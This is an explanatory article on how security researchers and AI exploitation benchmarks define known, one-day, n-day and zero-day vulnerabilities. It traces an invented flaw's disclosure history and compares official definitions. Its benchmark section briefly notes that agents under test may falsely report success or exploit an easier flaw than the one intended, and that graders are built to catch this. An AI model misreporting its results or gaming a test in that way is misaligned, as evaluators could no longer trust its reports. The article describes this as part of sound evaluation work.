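# Known, one-day and zero-day vulnerabilities: definitions and their use in exploitation benchmarks

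## How a software flaw is found, disclosed, fixed and attacked

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a program's intended security rules, for instance by reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Security researchers label vulnerabilities "known", "one-day" or "zero-day" according to who knows of them, whether a fix exists and whether attacks have begun. People who test whether AI systems can attack software use the same labels, often with different meanings.

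*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Besides coding mistakes, this includes careless configurations and unforeseen interactions between two systems that each work as designed. A coding mistake is the simplest case to follow.

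### The life of one flaw

Tern is an invented program that converts image files. Hospitals and universities run it on their own servers. Its maker, Ternworks, is the vendor. In March 2023, a Ternworks programmer writes a routine that reads an image's size from the file and uses it without checking it. If the size is wrong, Tern can write data outside the memory it has set aside. The next release includes the mistake, and nobody notices it for almost three years.

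In January 2026 a researcher runs Tern on thousands of deliberately damaged images, and one of them crashes it. That image is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw is real, but it only stops the program. An exploit would use the same flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run the attacker's own code on the hospital's server. These terms are not used consistently. Householder and colleagues count as an exploit any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if the effect is only to demonstrate the flaw. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC (the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988), applies "proof of concept" to actual examples of how to attack a flaw. So a published "PoC" may be anything from a crashing file to a finished attack.

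On 2 February, the researcher writes to Ternworks instead of publishing the flaw at once. This begins a coordinated disclosure, in which the people who know of the flaw share it privately with those who can fix it and withhold the details from the public during work on a fix. In the terms of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, she is both finder and reporter, and the hospital is a deployer because it will have to install any fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in if the vendor does not answer or if many vendors share the flaw.

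Many finders set a deadline. From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix came in time, the team waited up to 30 more days so that users could install it (Willis, 2025). The team replaced that policy in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls the old timeline clearly insufficient now that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one. Three days later, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The shorter deadlines start in 2027, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious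 bugs*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent case of two parties finding the same flaw. The security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, discovered and reported it independently.

Ternworks needs five weeks, and by 10 March it has a patch (a corrected version of the routine) and a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each flaw one name for everyone to use. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers and write the records. Such an organisation may assign a number before the flaw is public, but must reject the number if nobody ever discloses the flaw. Once it has disclosed the flaw, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The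 record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and must either give the flaw's type or cause or explain why that is still unclear.

Under the rules, authorities also assign numbers whether or not a fix is available. A published CVE record is therefore good evidence that a flaw is public, but no evidence of a patch, an exploit or an attack. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) worked from a copy of the catalogue with 418,263 records.

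On 17 March Ternworks releases the patch and an advisory, and the CVE record appears the same day. Attackers can read both the advisory and the record. Somebody compares the old and new versions of Tern to find what changed, and posts a working exploit on 20 March. Three days is slow by current standards; Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is released. On 2 April a hospital's security staff find traces of an attack through the flaw.

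Most deployers install the patch within weeks. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on users' machines, and some machines never get the fix. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists the usual reasons: the vendor has ended support, the vendor no longer exists, or the deployer has decided not to install the fix. The last unpatched copy of Tern runs on a forgotten university server until the server is shut down in 2029.

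### Six events and the orders they come in

Tern's story contains the six events that CERT/CC's researchers use to describe any disclosure. The definitions in the table follow CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*.

| Event | What has to happen | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | The vendor learns of the flaw, by whatever route | 2 February |
| Fix ready | The vendor has a fix it could deploy | 10 March |
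| Public aware | The public learns of the flaw | 17 March |
| Exploit public | Someone publishes enough detail for others to reproduce the exploit | 20 March |
| Attacks observed | Someone finds evidence that attackers used the flaw | 2 April |
| Fix deployed | The fix is running on the vulnerable systems | From 17 March; on one server, never |

Six events can occur in 720 different orders. A vendor has to know of a flaw before it can fix it, and the fix has to exist before anyone can install it, which leaves 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces the number to 70 with two simplifying assumptions: the vendor learns of the flaw before or immediately after the public does, and the public learns of it before or immediately after someone publishes an exploit. CERT/CC's ranking of these orders puts last the case where attacks come first and the vendor learns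 of the flaw only after an exploit is public. It puts first the case where every system has the fix before the public learns of the flaw.

The vendor of an online service can fix a flaw before it becomes public, because it runs the servers and can deploy the fix itself. With a product like Tern, deployers normally have to hear about the fix before they can install it, so the flaw tends to become public first, and attackers can exploit it until the fix is installed.

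These steps fairly often happen in a different order. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in Maven, a large repository of Java packages. In 12.05% of cases, the developers had written a fix but not yet released it when the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. In another 6.33%, the flaw appeared there before they had written a fix. Attacks can also begin long before disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as five orders of magnitude.

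CERT/CC deliberately treats "exploit public" and "attacks observed" as separate events. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that the two are only loosely linked, since many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked and many attacks use code that nobody publishes.

Dates for real flaws are also much harder to find than Tern's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 catalogued flaws with evidence of exploitation. Open records gave a disclosure date for 98.1% of them, some dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, and the date the vendor first learned of the flaw for none.

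The three labels have working definitions. A known vulnerability is a flaw with a public record. A one-day vulnerability, which security people more often call an n-day, is a flaw that somebody has publicly disclosed, usually with a fix, but that is still present on some systems. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor does not know of or has not fixed. The boundaries are disputed, and CERT/CC counts three competing definitions for "zero-day vulnerability" alone. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the term by whether a fix is public, so Tern's flaw was still a zero-day between 2 February and 17 March, when Ternworks knew of it but had released nothing.

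### Agents and exploitation benchmarks

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model inside a program that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results, repeating this until the job is done or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program a harness, or scaffold, and points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. The harness can make a considerable difference. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same browser flaw in two harnesses. The model executed code of its choosing with OpenAI's own command-line tool, but fell just short of that in the plain harness the researchers used for every model.

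An exploitation benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks for such agents. Each task has a vulnerable target, instructions, tools and a grader. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary applications, in V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. The target runs in an isolated environment that testers can rebuild identically for each attempt. By default the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Testers can supply or withhold each of these separately, so they can treat the instructions as an experimental variable. Lee and Brumley provide the patch and therefore call their test a "1-day" scenario.

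Agents are mostly given ordinary tools. ExploitBench provides six, including ways to run shell commands, read and write files, and submit work for grading. Lee and Brumley allow agents 300 turns, while Wang and colleagues allow two hours, a time limit that favours models that respond quickly.

Grading needs the most care because an agent may falsely report success or succeed at something other than the intended task. Each ExploitGym target holds a freshly generated secret that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. If the agent retrieves the secret, a second AI agent reviews the whole attempt and rejects it if the first agent used an easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. Lee and Brumley object to AI judges as biased and inaccurate, and instead rely on mechanical checks against untouched copies of the target. According to Anthropic, graders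 written as code are objective and repeatable but may fail on valid solutions that take an unexpected form, while model graders are flexible but can give different verdicts on the same work.

Agents also vary from one run to the next, so testers often give them several attempts. Pass at k, usually written pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimate in the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts. Testers make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and compute

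$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. For a task with 2 successes in 10 attempts the result is 20% at k = 1 and 78% at k = 5, with no change in the agent. Scores at different values of k are therefore not comparable. The estimate also assumes independent attempts, and it would mislead if an agent carried notes from one attempt to the next.

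The opposite of pass at k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits products that have to work every time. An agent with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. An attacker usually needs only one success, so pass at k is the more natural measure for exploitation. Against a real system, though, a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner, and a benchmark that resets the target after each failure doesn't account for this.

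A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 was almost certainly not trained on Tern's CVE record, but one with a cutoff that June may have been trained on the record, the patch and the posted exploit.

### Finding, triggering and exploiting

Attacking Tern involves three separate jobs. Finding the flaw means learning that the image routine contains a mistake. Triggering it means producing an input that makes the program misbehave. Exploiting it means turning that misbehaviour into something useful to an attacker, despite whatever defences the system has. The researcher in January found and triggered the flaw at the same time, with her damaged images. Someone who read the code closely might have found it without being able to trigger it. Whoever posted the exploit in March did not need to find the flaw,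 because the patch showed where it was.

Benchmarks start at different points in this sequence. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents 72 tasks built from publicly disclosed flaws in 12 projects and can run them in separate modes. In the end-to-end mode, the agent gets the code without a description of the flaw, so it must find the flaw before exploiting it. In the exploit-only mode, the agent gets the description and the attack's objective. Comparing the two modes helps show whether an agent fails because it cannot find the flaw or because it cannot build the exploit. ExploitGym starts even later, since its agents normally receive an input that already triggers the flaw.

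Lee and Brumley grade the steps from triggering a flaw to exploiting it in the most detail. Their 16 checks run from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and gaining partial control of its memory, to executing arbitrary code. Their complaint that existing benchmarks treat a crash as successful exploitation is too broad, since ExploitGym, published the same month, requires unauthorised code execution. Their results do show why it matters to distinguish a crash from exploitation. They gave agents 41 disclosed V8 flaws along with their patches. The eight publicly available models they tested reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often produced crashes, but only GPT-5.5 executed arbitrary code, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, did so on 18.

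## What "zero-day" means and why definitions disagree

"Zero-day" first described pirated software. In the pirate scene, known as warez, people counted the days since a program's official release, and a zero-day copy was one that circulated on release day or earlier. Getting such a copy could mean breaking into the developer's computers. People later used the term for the flaws that allowed these break-ins, and the number came to mean how many days a vendor has had to fix a flaw.

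People have started that count at different points. Computerwoche's *Analysts: 'Less than zero-day' threats often overlooked*, from about 2006, reports that "zero-day" then generally referred to attacks on flaws that were publicly known but still unpatched, such as two in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Alan Shimel, a security executive, called flaws the public had not heard of "less than zero-day". A writer at Securosis, a security research firm, accepted the distinction but thought the undisclosed flaw was the true zero-day, because somebody had discovered it (day zero) and the knowledge had not yet spread. Both senses are still in use.

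In September 2007, subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security professionals, tried to agree on a definition of "zero-day". Evron (2007), in *Re: defining 0day*, asked what the word should mean, regardless of earlier definitions. Charles Miller answered that it should be "banished from the lexicon entirely" because it was a boast taken from the warez scene. He added that every third party's exploit is zero-day to somebody. By the next day, as Perrin's (2007) reply under the same title shows, the participants were looking for a term for a flaw that has a working exploit and no protection short of switching the service off. Marvin Simkin, whom Perrin quoted, objected that an exploit working in a friendly researcher's lab is less urgent than one that attackers are using now. Grimes (2007), a columnist at InfoWorld, had already suggested plainer replacements that July, including "previously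 undisclosed vulnerability", but none displaced "zero-day".

### Definitions in official use

Current definitions of "zero-day" combine four facts: whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether a fix exists, whether the public knows of the flaw, and whether anyone has used it in an attack.

In *zero day attack*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines only the attack, as one that exploits a "previously unknown" flaw in hardware, firmware or software. The entry doesn't specify who must have been unaware of the flaw. An attack on Tern on 1 March, when Ternworks knew of the flaw and the public did not, would be a zero-day attack if "unknown" means unknown to the public, but not if it means unknown to the vendor. NIST took the wording from other government publications, and in its *Glossary* it warns readers against treating the entries as official or preferred definitions.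 Virginia's state IT agency (VITA) avoids the question of who must be unaware by accepting any of three conditions. Under VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, the flaw may be unknown to others, undisclosed to the vendor, or without a fix, so almost any attack before a patch qualifies.

The US government has a more exact definition in the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), through which officials decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence, military or police work. The charter, as quoted in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process*, defines a zero-day vulnerability as one that is "unknown to the vendor, exploitable, and not publicly known". The flaw need not have been used in an attack. CERT/CC finds the word "exploitable" puzzling, since the charter already defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone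 could exploit. The charter also counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is, so a private email to the vendor is enough to end its zero-day status.

Google has two definitions of "zero-day". Its threat intelligence group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, even if the vendor had known of it for months (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The group tracked 100 zero-days under this definition in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

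Google's Project Zero team applies a stricter rule. Its list, *0day "In the Wild"*, covers flaws that were detected in real attacks while neither the public nor the vendor knew of them. It leaves out flaws that attackers began exploiting between public disclosure and the patch, which the threat intelligence group would include. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) sorted the list by patch date and found 56 entries for 2023 and 32 for 2024, far below the threat intelligence group's totals. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the stricter rule, because Project Zero also leaves out unsupported software and products that it does not research.

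Microsoft's use of "zero-day" varies. Its *Mitigate zero-day vulnerabilities*, documentation for the Defender security product, describes a flaw that has no official patch and no public information about its risk, whether or not the vendor is aware of it. In May 2026, researchers published several flaws in Microsoft's products without telling the company first (six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*). Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) called these "zero-day vulnerabilities" too, though the phrase could refer to the flaws before publication. The rule that the news site BleepingComputer attributes to Microsoft clearly includes published flaws, since it covers any flaw that is publicly disclosed or under attack while no official fix is available.

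That rule caused an argument in March 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) found no pressing zero-days among the 77 or more flaws Microsoft had just fixed, while BleepingComputer counted two. Both flaws, one in SQL Server and one in .NET, were public before the patch, and nobody knew of any attacks, so the two sites differed only over the definition. Brian Krebs, who writes Krebs on Security, told a reader that a zero-day is "an unpatched and actively exploited vulnerability" and that using the word for flaws that have only been described in public is unnecessarily alarmist. CrowdStrike's *July 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts the two kinds separately, listing two exploited zero-days and one publicly disclosed zero-day among Microsoft's 622 fixes that month.

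The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company TrendAI, buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. ZDI's *FAQs* invites "previously unpatched" flaws, and its *About Us* applies "zero-day" to flaws that researchers report privately, but neither formally defines the term. TrendAI's *security 101 zero day vulnerabilities and exploits* defines a zero-day as a flaw that remains unpatched, even if it is public and the vendor knows of it. The vendor knows of a flaw for most of the time that ZDI handles it. ZDI's *Disclosure Policy* gives the vendor 120 days to respond with a fix. If the flaw is still unpatched after that and the vendor cannot reasonably explain the delay, ZDI publishes a limited advisory.

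| Body | Vendor must be unaware | Fix must be missing | Public must be unaware | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Unclear | Not stated | Unclear | Yes |
| US VEP charter | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Google threat intelligence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Project Zero's list | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Usage varies | Usage varies |
| ZDI and TrendAI | No | Yes | No | No |

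Researchers can go wrong by adopting one definition of "zero-day" and using data collected under another. *An Empirical Analysis of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Disclosed by the Zero Day Initiative* (Shet and Alsmadi, 2025) defines zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them or has released a patch, then analyses 415 ZDI disclosures from early 2024. ZDI buys flaws from researchers whether or not anyone has exploited them, so attackers may never have used most of the flaws behind the paper's severity patterns.

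### Six letters for six events

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC devised a notation that shows where such definitions differ. It assigns a letter to each of the six events in Tern's story: V (vendor aware), F (fix ready), D (fix deployed), P (public aware), X (exploit public) and A (attacks observed). Each letter is lowercase until its event happens and uppercase afterwards, so every flaw starts as vfdpxa. On the evening of 17 March, Tern's flaw was VFdPxa on a server that had not yet installed the patch.

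CERT/CC's *Case State Model Definition* allows 32 of the 64 possible combinations of its six letters, each of which has two settings. V has to come before F, and F before D, so the first three letters have only four possible settings: vfd, Vfd, VFd and VFD. Each of these can go with any of the eight settings of the other three letters.

Some of the letters have narrower meanings than they seem to. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* defines F by the day a fix is ready, whereas earlier researchers had used the day of its release. On 12 March, Ternworks had its fix but had not released it. Google's threat intelligence group, which goes by release, would have counted an attack that day as a zero-day, even though it would have come after F. A requires evidence of an attack. If investigators discover in June that attackers used a flaw in February, A turns capital only in June, but Google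 can add the flaw to the February total, as Charrier and colleagues expect to do with past incidents.

### Nine definitions and one history

CERT/CC identifies three definitions each for "zero-day vulnerability", "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack". A vulnerability is the flaw itself, an exploit is the means of using it, and an attack is the use of the flaw against a real system. CERT/CC associates the vulnerability definitions with a relatively low threat, the exploit definitions with a moderate one and the attack definitions with a high one.

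Imagine that Ternworks had been slower. The researcher tells the company on 2 February (V) and, with no fix after 90 days, publishes the flaw on 3 May (P). Somebody posts an exploit on 6 May (X), and a hospital finds traces of an attack on 10 May (A). Ternworks finishes and releases a patch on 20 May (F), and the hospital installs it the next day (D). The flaw passes through these states:

$$vfdpxa \xrightarrow{V} Vfdpxa \xrightarrow{P} VfdPxa \xrightarrow{X} VfdPXa \xrightarrow{A} VfdPXA \xrightarrow{F} VFdPXA \xrightarrow{D} VFDPXA$$

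In the table, ≺ means "happened before". The last column shows how many of CERT/CC's 70 possible orders of events meet each condition. These counts do not show how often each order occurs in practice.

| Definition | Condition | Slow-patch history | Orders that qualify, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: vendor and public both unaware | v and p | Only until 2 February | All, at the start |
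| Vulnerability: public before vendor aware | P ≺ V | No | 19 |
| Vulnerability: public before fix ready | P ≺ F | Yes | 42 |
| Exploit: public before vendor aware | X ≺ V | No | 4 |
| Exploit: public before fix ready | X ≺ F | Yes | 20 |
| Exploit: public before public aware of flaw | X ≺ P | No | 19 |
| Attack: before vendor aware | A ≺ V | No | 13 |
| Attack: before fix ready | A ≺ F | Yes | 32 |
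| Attack: before public aware of flaw | A ≺ P | No | 29 |

The Tern case meets all three conditions that compare an event with the fix, but none of those that compare it with the vendor's or the public's awareness. The researcher told Ternworks first and published before anyone attacked. Two people who disagree about whether "attackers hit Tern with a zero-day" could therefore both be right.

The official definitions also disagree about this flaw. Google's threat intelligence group and Krebs would call it a zero-day because of the attack on 10 May. Project Zero would leave it off its list. TrendAI would call it a zero-day until the patch on 20 May, and under the VEP charter it stopped being one on 2 February.

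A flaw can lose the zero-day label under the condition "v and p", which describes a moment, but not under the other eight, which describe an order of events that never changes afterwards. Both kinds of condition are in everyday use. Microsoft removes the zero-day tag in Defender when a patch ships, while Google still lists 90 zero-days for 2025, although all of them now have patches.

Tern's original history, in which the fix was ready before publication and the attack came last, is one of 8 orders out of 70 that meet none of the eight ordering conditions. The other 62 contain a zero-day of some kind by at least one definition. In the only order that meets all eight conditions, attacks come first, followed by a public exploit, public awareness, the vendor's awareness, a fix and its deployment.

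A reviewer of CERT/CC's work preferred to call a vulnerability a zero-day if an exploit is public before the vendor is aware of the flaw (X ≺ V). CERT/CC warns that a flaw can meet both this condition and P ≺ F, so two people may agree that it is a zero-day without noticing that they define the term differently. Only four orders of events meet the reviewer's condition, and all four are among the 42 that meet P ≺ F.

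### Exploits and export rules

The nine definitions extend Householder's earlier essay, *Like Nailing Jelly to the Wall*, about how hard it is to define "zero-day exploit". Householder wrote it in response to proposed changes to export controls on intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses.

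"Zero-day" is an especially hard term to use in export rules. An exporter has to know on the day of shipment whether a rule covers a piece of code. If the rule depends on whether the vendor knows about the flaw or has a fix ready, the exporter needs information held by another company, and the answer can change overnight without any change to the code.

CERT/CC's later definitions do not remove this difficulty. All three definitions of a zero-day exploit require X, and CERT/CC does not count privately held exploits as X. Most people would consider code that a broker sells secretly to one government a zero-day exploit, but these definitions exclude it. It enters the model only if somebody notices an attack, and then only as A. The notation works well for coordinating disclosures, which was its purpose, but poorly for describing the trade in exploits.

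### Why each group chooses its own test

For security staff, the next step depends on whether a fix exists. If there is no patch for Tern, a hospital running it can look for a workaround or disconnect the server, whether Ternworks learned of the flaw yesterday or in February. Microsoft says, for example, that when staff open a zero-day in Microsoft Defender, they see "attention required" instead of "update", with links to any workarounds and no due date, because there is nothing to install.

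Google (2023) takes the defender's view further. On Android, phone manufacturers sometimes did not pass on a patch that a component's original vendor had released. Google describes such publicly known flaws as functioning like zero-days, since the owner's only defence is to stop using the phone. Applied strictly, this reasoning makes the same flaw a zero-day on one phone and an old, fixed problem on another. It also makes unpatched flaws in abandoned products permanent zero-days. CERT/CC has a separate term, "forever day", for flaws that people expect to stay unpatched indefinitely.

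Governments that keep flaws for their own use care about secrecy. Officials use the VEP to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw, so they have nothing left to decide once the vendor or the public knows. CERT/CC finds that only two of the 32 states, vfdpxa and vfdpxA, meet the charter's definition. A flaw remains useful for attack in all 24 states where the fix is not deployed. The definition therefore covers the period when the government can choose whether to disclose, which can end long before an exploit stops working.

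People who count incidents can't count flaws that no one has reported, but they can count those found in attacks. These counts miss any attack that goes undetected. Project Zero calls each detected exploit a failure for the attacker and treats the rate of undetected use as a key unknown. Charrier and colleagues face the same problem with browsers, which accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days they tracked in 2025. They think the share fell partly because browsers are better defended and partly because attackers hide better.

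These totals also count flaws rather than attacks. The same group's total for mobile devices rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because several attacks chained three or more flaws together and each flaw was counted separately. Project Zero's stricter rule suits a different aim, which is to learn what attackers are capable of. An attacker who reads about a flaw in a public post has not shown any ability to find one.

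### New flaws and new behaviour

Builders of intrusion detectors, which monitor a network for signs of attack, often use "zero-day" for any attack that is new to the detector. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that this confuses new behaviour with new vulnerabilities, because an attack can use a new technique against a known flaw. They require a zero-day vulnerability to be a previously unknown flaw, with evidence that somebody exploited it before the vendor knew about it or it was publicly disclosed.

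Jibunoh and colleagues' main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that attackers used to run their own code on remote machines. This is one of the oldest goals in hacking, but achieving it through a trusted logging tool was new. The flaw had been there for more than eight years, and they know of no machine-learning detector that reported it in that time. Soon after disclosure, several vendors could detect variations of the attack.

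Jibunoh and colleagues combined three collections into 937 records and concluded that documented zero-day attacks all exploit undisclosed flaws. That result follows partly from how the records were selected. The two large collections, Project Zero's list and the Czech database ZERO-DAY-CZ, include only exploited software flaws. The third, a set of 42 incidents, was open to any mechanism of attack but came partly from vulnerability catalogues. The records also fit the criteria for a zero-day attack only loosely. ZERO-DAY-CZ, which supplied 892 records before duplicates were removed, collects flaws observed before a patch was available, even if the vendor already knew about them. The paper also names Heartbleed among real zero-day attacks, although that flaw became public alongside a fix.

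A detector can score well on unfamiliar behaviour without being tested on any undisclosed flaw. Shet and Alsmadi summarise an experiment in which researchers tested models on attack types they had left out of training. One model reached an average "zero-day detection rate" of 92.45%, though detection of one type sometimes fell below 20%. The attacks came from existing research datasets and were new only to the model. Some AI benchmarks similarly use "zero-day" for tests in which the agent gets no description of a flaw that is already public.

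## Known, one-day and n-day vulnerabilities, and the records that date them

Calling a flaw "known" doesn't specify who knows about it or how much they know. Ternworks knew about Tern's flaw six weeks before the CVE record appeared, and somebody posted an exploit almost two weeks before anyone found traces of an attack. An agent attacking a "known" flaw might therefore find a finished exploit online, or only a short description.

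### Four senses of "known"

Public records contain the least evidence of when a vendor learned of a flaw. Organisations that assign CVE numbers typically reserve one when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and publish the record later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses the number of days between reservation and publication to estimate how long a vendor knew of a flaw before the public did. This works poorly when the vendor never answered and the researcher got the number from an independent organisation. Discovery dates are no better a guide to when the vendor knew. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found them for only 362 of their 3,758 exploited flaws, and all but one came from Red Hat, which distributes Linux. These dates show when Red Hat heard of the flaw, and 53% of them fall after the public disclosure.

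A CVE record shows that a flaw is public, but most public flaws have no public exploit. Of about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, about 4.5% had public exploit code by late October 2026 and about 1.6% had known attacks, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Exploit code doesn't reliably lead to attacks. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Google's security firm Mandiant studied flaws disclosed in 2023 and knew of no attacks on 72% of those with a public proof of concept or exploit. Some of that code may never have worked. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out, posting a proof of concept doesn't establish that it works.

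In its strongest sense, "known" means that somebody has reported attacks using the vulnerability. The best-known list of such vulnerabilities is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy took 1,766 entries from it and 3,302 from a private catalogue called Previdian. CISA chooses entries to suit the needs of US federal agencies, so its coverage is uneven. It had listed 72% of the flaws with known attacks in products from 13 large US firms, but only 6% of those in Chinese firms' products. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked it.

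### One-day, n-day and forever-day

The n in "n-day" stands for the number of days since disclosure, so a one-day flaw would literally be one disclosed yesterday. AI researchers seldom use "one-day" that way. In Lee and Brumley's "1-day" test, for example, the label refers to the patch that agents receive.

Sources disagree about whether an n-day needs a fix. Help Net Security describes n-days as publicly disclosed flaws with patches available. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that Mandiant counts a flaw as an n-day if attackers first exploit it after a patch is available. This definition requires exploitation rather than public disclosure, so a patched flaw that nobody has attacked is neither a zero-day nor an n-day. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses "n-day exploitation" for cases where the first evidence of attacks comes after the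 CVE record, whether or not a fix exists.

Flaws often remain unfixed for weeks or months after they become public. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% of the security issues were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, where developers fixed 40.86% of the flaws only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. "Publicly disclosed and unpatched" describes such flaws more clearly than "n-day", which staff at a hospital running the affected software could take to mean that they can install a fix.

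A forever-day is a vulnerability that is expected to stay unpatched indefinitely, and it may have no fix at all. CERT/CC lists three causes: the vendor has ended support, the vendor no longer exists, or the deployer refuses to install patches. Only the third can involve a fix that already exists, and it is the easiest to reverse. CERT/CC leaves out vendors that refuse to fix a product they still support, because those vendors could change their minds. The forgotten university server running Tern is close to the third case, although nobody there chose to leave it unpatched.

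Forever-days can be missing from the statistics. Mandiant excludes flaws in products that are no longer supported from its zero-day count, and it counts a flaw as an n-day only if a patch exists. If attackers exploit a new flaw in an abandoned router and no patch ever appears, the flaw fits neither category.

### The patch gap

Tern's patch gap was at least 16 days for the hospital that found traces of an attack on 2 April, assuming it had not yet installed the patch. For the forgotten university server, the gap lasted years. Each installation has its own patch gap, so an average can obscure neglected machines that stay unpatched for much longer.

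A fix can also reach users in stages. A library's developers release a fix, a distributor such as Red Hat builds its own corrected package, and a hospital installs the package weeks later. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* cites work by Nappa and colleagues on 1,593 vulnerabilities, in which the time between patch releases had a median of 11 days and a maximum of 118. If several programs share the faulty code, the first fix released may reveal the flaw in the others.

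In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers were most likely to begin exploiting an n-day within a month of the patch, and they had begun exploiting nearly all the n-days in the data within six months. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between an n-day's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by several groups has been shrinking. They see this as a sign that espionage groups linked to China are getting better at developing exploits and sharing them with one another.

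### Five boundary cases

Definitions of "zero-day" that match for vulnerabilities with simple histories can differ in the five cases below. In each case, attackers are already using the flaw.

Suppose first that Tern's source code is public, and the corrected routine appears in it on 10 March, a week before the release. Anyone can then read the fix, including attackers, who no longer have to find the flaw themselves, but no hospital can install it yet. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a real record whose "patch" link leads to a source-code change that is in no release yet. They also found a record with the opposite error, which made a flaw look unpatched although the fixed version had come out 20 days before disclosure. On 12 March, Tern's flaw would still be a zero-day under TrendAI's definition, because Tern remains unpatched. Google's threat intelligence group would probably agree, though its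 rule refers to a patch being "publicly available", which arguably describes a public source-code change. The flaw is not a zero-day under the VEP charter or Project Zero's rule, because Ternworks knows of it.

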